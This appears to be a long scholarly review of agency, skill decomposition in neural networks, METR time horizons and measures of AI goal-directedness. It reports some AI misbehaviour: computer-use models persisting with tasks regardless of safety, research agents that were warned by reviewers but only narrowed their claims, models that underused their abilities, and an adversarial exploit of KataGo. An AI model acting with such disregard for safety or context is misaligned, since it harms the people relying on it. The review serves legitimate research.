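Biologists' attempts to build a cell are a good test of how much they can do with separate components. In 2001 Yoshihiro Shimizu and his colleagues individually purified about 30 proteins from *E. coli* and mixed them with ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins, and other ingredients. The mixture made new proteins, so these parts can be specified and tested separately. But it didn't replace its own parts as they wore out, and it eventually stopped. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter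 of Time*, note that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch. They think doing so will require understanding how the processes work together over time, not just adding more chemicals.

López-Díaz and Gershenson try to combine two traditions in a theory they call "computationally enactivist". Enactivists hold that thinking is something a self-maintaining body does in its dealings with the world. López-Díaz and Gershenson agree, but complain that enactivists don't always say what internal organisation this takes. Computationalists do describe internal organisation, but they leave out the body that has to keep rebuilding itself. The new theory distinguishes four properties:

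- A system is autonomous if it regenerates the parts that constrain its own processes, as a cell replaces its enzymes, while taking in matter from outside.
- It is goal-directed if what it maintains tends to keep it viable.
- It is an agent if it also adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen.
- It is open-ended if it can change what it measures, how it acts and the norms by which it succeeds or fails.

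López-Díaz and Gershenson don't treat these as ordered levels, and they allow for exceptions. Time is essential to their theory because a system's parts wear out and are replaced at different rates. An enzyme may complete a reaction in a fraction of a second and last for hours, so a cell that makes a replacement now is preparing for a later breakdown. To model this, they use a network of probabilities in which different variables change at different times and the probabilities depend on the system's history and material.

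They criticise *Defining Agency* for basing agency on stability, which even a flame or thermostat can have. This seems unfair, since Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly exclude systems whose norms come from outside. The new theory's main improvement is to separate properties that a researcher could look for one at a time, although the list of signs to look for is still provisional.

The theory also makes it harder to argue that agency can't be computed. If the probabilities change according to a rule, a computer can follow the rule. If they don't, the model leaves out something the theory needs to explain. The first option seems better, and under it López-Díaz and Gershenson can still say that a computer running the model is not an agent, because nothing in the computer wears out and returns as the model describes.

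### Goals without thoughts

The relevance claim needs a task that belongs to the system itself. Self-maintenance may supply one, but it doesn't follow that the system's states are about anything in particular. When one of Adler's bacteria swims towards a chemical it can't eat, its receptors may be signalling food, incorrectly, or that chemical, correctly. The bacterium's need for energy explains why the trip was a failure, but not which of these its internal state meant. The frog and the pellet raise the same problem, and basing the norm on the frog's present needs instead of its ancestors doesn't solve it.

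A person's needs determine even less of what she thinks and wants. The host will survive whether or not she pleases her sister's friend. Self-maintaining habits might explain why she cares about guests at all, but they don't explain how she can think of the friend and the inspector as two people, or wonder whether a dinosaur had feathers. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from the first cells to human autonomy, but that history doesn't by itself explain how thoughts get their content. A plant rebuilds itself and turns its leaves to the light, so it probably meets all three of the 2009 conditions, yet few people would say it thinks about the sun.

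## Skills as components of trained networks, 1999–2026

Trained networks are a better test of the decomposition claim than plants. People choose what to train a network for, whereas a plant's goals may be its own. But a plant can do very little, while networks can translate, write programs and play chess, and researchers can look inside a network for the parts that produce these skills.

Researchers need a definition of a skill before they can look for one. In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh published a definition that is now standard in reinforcement learning. They called a skill an option and gave it three parts:

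- a set of situations in which the agent can start it
- a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions while the option lasts
- a stopping condition, which gives the probability that the option ends in each situation.

Filling the kettle could be an option for a robot that makes tea. The option can start when the kettle is under the tap, its policy turns the tap on and holds the kettle steady, and it ends when the water reaches the fill line.

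The hammering unit of 1960 has much the same structure as an option, but someone who followed it exactly would never stop hitting a bent nail. Sutton and his colleagues let the agent interrupt an option when the best alternative has a higher value than continuing. If continuing to hammer is worth 3 points and answering the door is worth 5, the agent answers the door. They proved that an agent with accurate values never does worse by switching in this way. The agent needs no separate test for bent nails or visitors, but the values depend on everything else it could be doing. An engineer can therefore write the option by itself, but can't specify when to abandon it without knowing the larger task.

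### Skills written by hand and skills found by learning

Sutton and his colleagues tested their idea on an agent that moved around a grid of four rooms, and wrote its options for walking to each doorway by hand. Engineers still make inventories of this kind. *A Taxonomy of Construction Task Activities for Robot Workers* (Sakib, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work in 91 descriptions of construction tasks and 30 instructional videos to 41 basic actions. Its skill of fastening something with a power tool consists of positioning the hardware, positioning the tool, pressing the trigger and pushing.

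The list shows that people can describe a lot of construction work in 41 terms. It is much weaker evidence that a robot with 41 routines could do the work, because Sakib and colleagues tried only four activities on a robot arm and wrote a script for each. The term for swinging the arm while holding an object covers both hammering a nail and chipping mortar with a chisel. A robot might need quite different controls for these, so the shared term may not correspond to a single component.

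A network can also learn its options. In 2017 Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Precup trained one to learn each option's policy and stopping condition from reward alone. The learned options tended to shrink to a single step, or one option came to cover the whole task. A later version penalised the agent slightly for switching options, which made them last longer. The engineers' choice of penalty therefore partly determined when a learned skill ended.

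Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, think it matters philosophically whether a skill is programmed or learned. They follow Gilbert Ryle, who distinguished habits, in which each performance copies the last, from skills, in which each performance changes the next. On their view, a chess program with fixed rules has neither. Its ability is more like the fragility of a glass, because it will lose to the same strategy repeatedly without adapting. A system trained by reinforcement learning acquires its abilities through something like practice.

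Most networks stop learning when their developers release them. In 2022 Tony Wang and his colleagues trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any person, and their program eventually won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15. KataGo kept losing to it because playing games did not change its network. By Ryle's test, a released network has something closer to a very flexible habit than to a skill. Kasirzadeh and McGeer partly allow for this by putting such systems' abilities in a third category, neither quite human habits nor quite human skills.

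### Whether language models learn discrete skills

Language models make fewer errors in predicting text as they get larger, and the improvement is remarkably smooth. If they learned separate skills, one might expect it to come in jumps. In 2023 Eric Michaud and his colleagues at MIT showed how separate skills could produce a smooth curve. Suppose a network learns the most useful skills first, and text calls for the $k$th most useful skill with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. After the network has learned $n$ skills, the error that remains is roughly proportional to

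$$\sum_{k>n}k^{-(\alpha+1)}\approx\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

If the exponent $\alpha$ is 0.5, a network has to learn four times as many skills to halve the remaining error. It may learn each skill suddenly, but thousands of small jumps together look like a smooth curve. Other theories predict the same curve without separate skills, so the curve is poor evidence that such skills exist. Michaud and his colleagues also found groups of predictions that seemed to rely on the same mechanism in a small language model. In one group, the model continued numbered sequences, and in another it ended lines at the right width.

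In 2025 Michaud, Asher Parker-Sartori and Max Tegmark deleted parts of language models to see whether they could keep one such skill and discard the others. They found that a skill often had no separate set of parts. In an artificial task where some skills built on others, networks learned certain narrow skills much faster when they were also trained on the simpler ones. A network may therefore learn skills one at a time without forming a component for each.

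Other researchers test whether a model can combine skills. In 2023 Dingli Yu and colleagues published Skill-Mix, a test that picks several skills and a topic at random and asks for a short text that shows them all. When asked to write about sewing using a metaphor and a self-serving bias, among other things, GPT-4 described itself as a needle in a labyrinth and blamed its mistakes on cheap thread. GPT-4 could often combine five skills. With 100 skills and 100 topics there are about 7.5 billion five-skill requests, so it can't have seen most of them in training. But the test is easy in another respect, because a writer can often deal with the skills one after another, whereas someone looking after a guest has to let what she notices about the guest change how she makes the tea.

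Work from 2025 suggests that a model can have two skills without being able to combine them. Lifan Yuan and his colleagues taught a language model a set of invented functions on strings of letters. If one function reverses a word and another doubles every letter, applying them in turn to "tea" gives "aet" and then "aaeett". Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions taught the model to combine pairs it had not practised together, and also longer chains, while training it to imitate correct answers did not. This ability carried over to a different task whose basic skills the model already knew, which suggests that combining is partly a skill of its own.

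The results in mathematics were less encouraging. In the same year, Yiyou Sun and his colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on separate kinds of mathematics problem, then tested them on problems that needed both kinds of reasoning. The models improved a good deal on harder versions of what they had practised but only a little on the combinations. The string functions had clear inputs and outputs and a stated order, whereas in the mathematics problems the models had to work out how the two methods fitted together.

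### Vectors that add or trigger a task

The most direct evidence that a network has something like separate skills comes from arithmetic on its internal numbers. In 2022 Gabriel Ilharco and his colleagues took a network with weights $\theta_0$, trained it further on a task to get $\theta_A$, and called the difference $\tau_A=\theta_A-\theta_0$ a task vector. They could then add two tasks to the original network without more training:

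$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_0+\lambda(\tau_A+\tau_B)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly to apply the change. Networks with two added image-recognition tasks did almost as well as networks trained for one. The researchers also trained a version of GPT-2 on toxic text and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which reduced its share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent.

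In 2023 two groups found a different kind of task vector, which works without changing the model's weights. If a prompt lists pairs such as "hot, cold" and "big, small", a language model will usually continue with opposites. Eric Todd and his colleagues had a model read such lists and averaged the output of a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. When they added this average to the model's activity as it read a new word, the model often gave the word's opposite, even with no examples in the prompt.

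Later studies confirmed that Ilharco's and Todd's methods both work, but suggested that Todd's is less general than it had seemed. In 2025 Oğuz Kağan Hitit and his colleagues compared six ways of merging language models and found that Ilharco's, the oldest and simplest, was the only one that reliably improved the models. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt found that when models learn from examples in a prompt, they depend heavily on attention heads of the kind Todd had identified. But when Pavel Tikhonov and his colleagues tried 3,096 tasks on one model, a single vector worked well for some kinds of task and badly for others. Complex tasks seemed to need several vectors, each for a different part of the answer.

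A vector that triggers a task also need not contain the mechanism that performs it, so removing the vector would not show how that mechanism works or whether other tasks use parts of it. The experiments on rats with brain damage were more informative because each injury removed one way of pressing a lever and spared the other. Michaud's attempts to delete skills are closer to that kind of test, and Michaud found skills that overlap.

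### The arithmetic of a hundred steps

Suppose an engineer does have 100 separate components, and each works 99 per cent of the time. If a task needs all of them and they fail independently, the whole task succeeds with probability

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

For the task to succeed nine times out of ten, each step would have to work about 99.9 per cent of the time. A machine can therefore fail most long tasks even though every part has passed a fairly strict test, so its failures don't show that a part is missing.

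The calculation assumes that one error ruins the task. If the machine detects and corrects nine errors out of ten, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and the chance of success rises to about 90 per cent. Errors can also cause more errors. In 2025 Akshit Sinha and his colleagues gave language models a long series of simple additions, and found that the models made more mistakes when the preceding text already contained some. Testing one step at a time would not reveal this effect. Making the models larger didn't remove it, although letting them reason before answering greatly reduced it.

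Dividing the work into smaller steps can help. If a system makes three independent attempts at each step and uses the majority answer, the majority is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and all 100 steps succeed with a probability of 97 per cent. In 2025, Elliot Meyerson and his colleagues used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They had a small language model choose each move separately, with almost no information about earlier moves, and the system made no uncorrected errors.

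This is one of the clearest successes for the decomposition claim with language models, because the engineers could specify and test the move-choosing component separately. However, the puzzle has a known method, which the researchers included in the model's instructions. As with the General Problem Solver and the monkey-and-bananas problem, people had already decided what mattered at each step.

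### Half-lives and time horizons

The research organisation METR measures how well AI agents do on whole tasks, mostly in software. It pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is predicted to succeed four times out of five.

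Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposed that the arithmetic of repeated steps explains these results. If each minute of human work carries the same risk of ending the attempt, success declines like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample. An agent with a 50% horizon of $h$ completes a task of length $t$ with probability

$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

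Setting the success probability to 0.8 gives $t=h\log_2(1/0.8)\approx 0.32h$, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, $h$. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that it was between a sixth and a quarter. The gap between the two horizons is wider for two later models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant rate | 80% horizon measured |
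|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, enlarged set of tasks | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 63 min |

The figures for Opus 4.6 date from February 2026. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 per cent, and that the results were becoming more sensitive to analytical choices. Reducing the 50% horizon by the full 20 per cent would still give a prediction of 3 hours 44 minutes, far above 63 minutes.

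In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a curve with an additional number, $k$:

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale. If $k$ is 1, the risk is constant, and if $k$ is lower, the risk appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of $k$ around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With $k$ at 0.6, the 80% horizon should be about 0.15 of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. This is closer to 27 minutes but still too high. Ord was puzzled that the estimate of $k$ for Opus 4.5 was no lower than for other agents, and suggested that the data for any single model might be too noisy.

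A simpler explanation is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 20 hours and the other half 30 minutes. The risk is constant within every task, but the 50% horizon for the whole set is 118 minutes and the 80% horizon is only 21 minutes, where Ord's formula would predict 38. The hard tasks lower the success rate even at short lengths, and most successes at long lengths come from the easy tasks.

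METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it has a 50 per cent chance of success on each mixed task, two attempts at the same task would both succeed about 42 per cent of the time, averaged across all the tasks. If it had a 50 per cent chance on every task, both attempts would succeed only 25 per cent of the time.

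Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, bases a method on this difference. A horizon curve alone can't show whether the risk falls during a task. When the 80% horizon on METR's kind of curve is no more than a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, as in both pairs in the table, tasks with constant risks could account for the entire curve. Repeated attempts at the same task can distinguish between these possibilities. Zhao found no model in METR's data for which repeated attempts showed a falling risk. For the five strongest models in the original data, the attempts suggested a rising risk, as one would expect if errors accumulate.

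That result depends on assumptions that can't be checked against METR's data, and Zhao says AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding. A rising risk could also mean only that difficulty grows faster than the time humans need. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. A minute of human work therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of steps for a machine. To find out how errors accumulate, researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths.

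Errors in the human times are a less likely explanation for the gap between the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in these times could raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3. But if every human time were wrong by the same factor, the ratio between the horizons would stay the same.

METR's choice of tasks also limits what its figures can show about components. METR excludes work that is easily divided into independent pieces, so it counts solving 1,000 one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals another problem. The calculation with 100 independent steps fits the excluded tasks better than the ones METR uses.

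### Matching capabilities to jobs

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues that the 80% horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. An employer therefore can't rely on a single horizon to decide which jobs to give a machine.

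Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, propose measuring an AI system's capabilities instead of its performance on tasks. They compare a system to a high jumper. We learn little from knowing that she has cleared 85 per cent of her jumps, but if she can clear two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three. They list 18 capabilities, including working memory and theory of mind, and have a language model rate how much of each a test question demands, from 0 to 5. They then use a system's answers to estimate the level it can reach on each capability. They also asked 410 employees in six fields how important each capability was for their work.

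The match between a system and a job is a weighted average, which can hide a weakness. Suppose a job requires level 3 in both memory and planning, weighted equally. A system that scores 5 for memory and 1 for planning averages 3, but it can't do the job. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't show whether a system meets a minimum, and recommend using them to choose what to try out first. A profile of separate capabilities could support the decomposition claim if it predicted success on whole jobs that weren't used to construct it. Even then, the capabilities would describe the system's behaviour, and its network might not be divided in the same way.

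### Agents that could do the engineering but not the research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents that can do the parts of a research project can do the whole project. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model for tables has learned to handle. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with 3,000 dollars for model use and a separate budget for computing. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

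The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to their own, but tested them badly.

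The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind it wanted could work, which one author called "a huge leap". Both agents could get reviews of their drafts from other AI systems and from a copy of the model that saw only the paper. That copy never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and the reviews raised many of the objections the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, though both had more than half of the model budget left at the end.

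These failures resemble those of the brain-injured patients who passed standard tests but failed at their errands. Reminders as simple as a tone helped such patients a good deal. The agents had far more informative reminders, since the reviews described what was wrong, but they didn't change their approach. Being able to find a fault and run a new experiment was evidently not enough for them to decide that the fault required one.

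The study covered only two questions, with a few runs. The reviewers knew a machine had written the papers, and some of the researchers were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. The agents also had to hand in a paper, which may have encouraged them to report a negative result rather than keep looking. A second attempt at the question about tables, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had many of the same problems, so one faulty program is unlikely to explain them. That agent used its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, leaving little for testing the best one properly.

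METR has since found a similar weakness in other work that requires judgement. In November 2026 it published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, models kept improving quickly at tasks that a program can check. But when models designed new tests for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

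A defender of the decomposition claim can say that the agents lacked one component, the ability to judge when an approach has failed. Developers may well be able to train this ability, and a model with it would probably write better papers. It would count as a component only if they could test it separately from the others, for example by showing a model unfinished projects and asking which to abandon. The AI reviewers have not passed such a test. They rejected the agents' drafts, but both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers recognised bad research or would have rejected anything.

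Success would have been just as hard to interpret. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a similar agent built an iPhone app and got it published without help. As with AlphaZero, nobody had written separate routines for the parts of the job. To support the decomposition claim, researchers would have to find such routines inside the network and show that they could remove or replace one without damaging the others. The failed papers don't refute the claim either, but they show that a list of skills an agent has passed tests on can leave out whatever makes it use them at the right time. Measuring that requires separating an agent's abilities from its use of them in pursuit of a goal.

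## Measuring goal-directedness apart from capability, 2018–2026

An agent that hands in a bad paper may be unable to write a better one, or it may be able to but not do it. The paper alone doesn't show which. Since 2018 researchers have tried to quantify how goal-directed a system's behaviour is, and more recently to measure this separately from the system's capability.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

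Under Dennett's intentional stance, we credit a system with goals if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and two colleagues turned this idea into a calculation. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) explains that the calculation gives the probability that an observed system is an agent pursuing some goal rather than just a device. Suppose a mouse can smell whether cheese is to its left or right, and goes to the cheese ten times out of ten. A device that moved at random would get all ten right in about one set of ten out of 1,000. An agent that wanted the cheese and made mistakes 5 per cent of the time would do so in about 600 sets out of 1,000. The mouse's record strongly favours the agent over the random device. But a device wired to turn towards the smell of cheese would find it just as reliably, so the answer also depends on which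 devices the researcher considers and how likely she thought each explanation was beforehand.

MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure of their own, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It gives a system a high score if an observer who supposes that it is pursuing a particular goal can predict its choices much better than by guessing. For the mouse, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The researcher chooses a possible goal and gives it a utility, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
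2. For each level of success the mouse could have, she works out the most random behaviour that would produce it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does.
3. She finds the level that best predicts what the mouse actually does, and subtracts the score she would get by guessing.

For a single choice among $n$ options, the measure is

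$$\text{MEG}=\max_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln p_\beta(d)\right]-\ln\frac{1}{n}$$

Here $d$ is the mouse's actual choice, $p_\beta(d)$ is the probability the researcher's model gave to that choice, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the modelled mouse pursues the cheese. If the real mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model does too, and the score is

$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2-\ln 0.5\approx -0.50+0.69=0.19$$

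A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location explains its choices equally well.

This measure doesn't reliably separate wanting the cheese from being able to find it. Suppose the mouse misses the cheese one time in five because its sense of smell is poor. If the researcher's model includes only where the cheese is and where the mouse goes, the mouse scores 0.19. If the model also includes what the mouse smells, the same movements score 0.69, because the mouse always makes the best choice given what it smells.

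MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which variables the researcher includes. In the extreme case, any system that behaves predictably gets a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Scoring a language model only on the text it writes, and not on what the text brings about, would therefore be uninformative. They recommend treating the score as evidence about goal-directedness from a particular set of variables, since a low score may only mean that the researcher looked at the wrong ones.

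The measure also can't always distinguish a means from an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices are connected with a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome. For example, if the mouse's choices affect its hunger tomorrow only through whether it eats the cheese tonight, the mouse scores at least as high for eating the cheese as for being full tomorrow. This helps in looking for signs of a distant goal, since they should appear early. But it doesn't settle which outcome is the goal, a problem that also arises in Scheffler's thermostat example.

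### What a model could do and what it does

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, took capability into account directly. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

$$\text{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

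$R_{\text{actual}}$ is the average result the model achieves, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the average result the model would achieve if it fully used its capabilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give a tower of 14 cm on average, full use of the model's capabilities would give 18 cm, and the model's actual towers average 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 14)/(18 − 14), or 0.75. The tallest possible tower might be 19 cm, but the model would still score 1 if it averaged 18 cm, because the measure doesn't penalise it for abilities it lacks.

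The difficult part is estimating $R_{\text{full}}$. In the experiment, blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and a model could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size in measuring every block and always used the two that seemed tallest. The average height of the simulated towers was their estimate of what the model could do.

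In this task, if one block is 8 cm tall and another is 9 cm, a single reading of each puts them in the wrong order about one time in five. Averaging nine readings of each reduces this to less than one time in 100.

All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most of them then failed to build the best towers, which suggests they had measured too little. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure each several times, but it went ahead without doing so and built a poor tower.

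The other main tasks were to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers despite random disturbances and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia, and to do all of this without being told the heights. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Both scored very highly on building the towers despite disturbances, although neither did that task perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the others when they also had to decide which towers to build.

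Language models often do worse as their input gets longer, which could have explained the results. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the three Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they organised the work themselves, even though the text was at least as long, so length was not the main explanation. There were exceptions, notably Gemini 1.5 Flash.

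The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. They also ranked similarly on how often they measured a block when that was their only task and, except for the Gemini models, on how willing they were to rebuild a tower that kept falling down. Everitt and colleagues took this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model. But the similar rankings could also come from many separate elements that the tasks share, as could the correlations between mental tests, and eight models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

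Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers only modestly, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even when encouraged, the model did much less than its measured ability would have allowed. The researchers show this result for only one model and one task.

The measure assumes that models make a full effort on the small tasks. If they are careless there too, $R_{\text{full}}$ is too low and the score is too high. In the tower example, an estimate of 17.5 cm instead of 18 would raise the score from 0.75 to 0.86. Models may also have been pursuing a goal other than building the tallest tower. Developers sometimes train them to keep their answers short, which could lead them to stop measuring sooner.

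These models are now old. Everitt and colleagues ran them in March and April 2025, and left out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer models, so the current size of the gap is unclear.

Later studies of other tasks show why the correction for capability matters. *EVM-QuestBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for blockchain transactions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did reasonably well on single transactions but passed only 13 of 45 tasks with several steps, while the best models passed between 33 and 41. The study attributes the difference to missing capabilities. This may well be correct, but the gap could also be described as a lack of goal-directedness, and only an estimate of what the model could have done would distinguish the two explanations.

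A model can also pursue a goal too single-mindedly. *Just Do It!?* (2025) reports that models operating a computer showed an intention to continue regardless of safety, feasibility or context in 80.8 per cent of its tasks on average. The small model Qwen2.5-7B showed this intention in 84.4 per cent of tasks but carried it out in only 21.1 per cent, because it often lacked the ability. A model could skip the measurements a task needs and still persist with an impossible one, so a single score for goal-directedness may combine traits that ought to be measured separately.

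### Keys, doors and the inside of the network

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a model's behaviour and examined its internals. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI has published, navigate to a goal square in a grid written as text. In one version the model had to fetch a key to get past a locked door, and it succeeded in all 100 attempts.

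In a second version there was no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Some pickups may have been accidental, because entering the key's square was enough to pick it up. In a third version, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked it up 67.3 per cent of the time, and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without the key.

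The first two versions resemble the outcome devaluation experiments with rats. The model picked up the key 100 per cent of the time when it was useful and 17 per cent when it was not, a drop we would expect of goal-directed action. The remaining pickups look more like a habit. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training texts to associate keys with progress in games.

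The researchers then used probes, small networks trained to read information from a larger network's internal activity. From the activity before the model began reasoning, a probe could identify the contents of a given grid square about 70 per cent of the time. It usually placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at locating walls. After the model had reasoned, the probe's map became less accurate, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. Reasoning seems to have shifted the readable information from the grid's layout to the next move.

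On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right according to the map the probe recovered. If the model was acting on that map, many of its failures came from errors in the map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. This would be a simple case of error about an object, which the relevance claim needs to explain.

However, a probe can find information that a network never uses, and the evidence that the model used the map is weak. Some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. Across all moves, the real grid accounted for the model's behaviour better than the recovered map did, although allowing for several possible positions of the model and the goal improved the map's fit. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once.

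Some of the same researchers studied this difference between having information and using it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity to estimate what it believed about its situation, and its moves to estimate how much it valued each square. They then calculated the gap, which is the value the model lost by not making the best move given its own beliefs. Suppose the model is 80 per cent sure that the way to the right is open, and going right is worth 5 points if it is open and nothing if it isn't. Going right is then worth 4 points on average. If the model instead goes up for a certain 3 points, the gap is 1 point.

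The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the probes decoded the model's situation less precisely afterwards. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model's output correctly stated that a wall blocked its way, but the model moved into the wall anyway. This closely resembles the behaviour of the people who could state a rule but neglected it. The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers' estimate of the model's values predicted only 29.2 per cent of its moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions.

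A programming experiment provides stronger evidence that a network uses an internal state as a goal. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, lists of two to four tasks for a program to perform, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. Just before the model began each task, they could read which task it was about to do from the output of 122 of its attention heads. When they copied this output into a run in another programming language, the model usually wrote code for the copied task in that language. The same internal state therefore led to different code with the same result, much as Macfarlane's rats used different movements to reach the same food.

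The model repeatedly rereads the list of jobs and compares it with the code it has already written. It doesn't seem to store its current goal and carry it forward. When Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what 250 of the heads read from the list, the model switched to the substituted job about 94 per cent of the time. Whether this counts as having a goal depends partly on whether a goal has to be a single lasting state. Some psychologists think that people also retrieve their goals when they need them, so a system that looks up its goals should still be able to count as having them.

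This fits the suggestion from the coffee-making models that goals may be separable even if the routines that serve them are not. But the separation is incomplete. Blocking the 122 heads from reading the instructions had little effect because other parts of the network took over, but blocking 250 heads greatly reduced the model's success. The goals also came from the user's list, and Sen Sharma and colleagues note that models of this size don't reliably keep to a goal when an unexpected obstacle appears.

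### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Their main objection is that a researcher can describe a goal in more or less detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Adding a condition to the description gives a different goal, and there is no general way to tell from behaviour which description is right.

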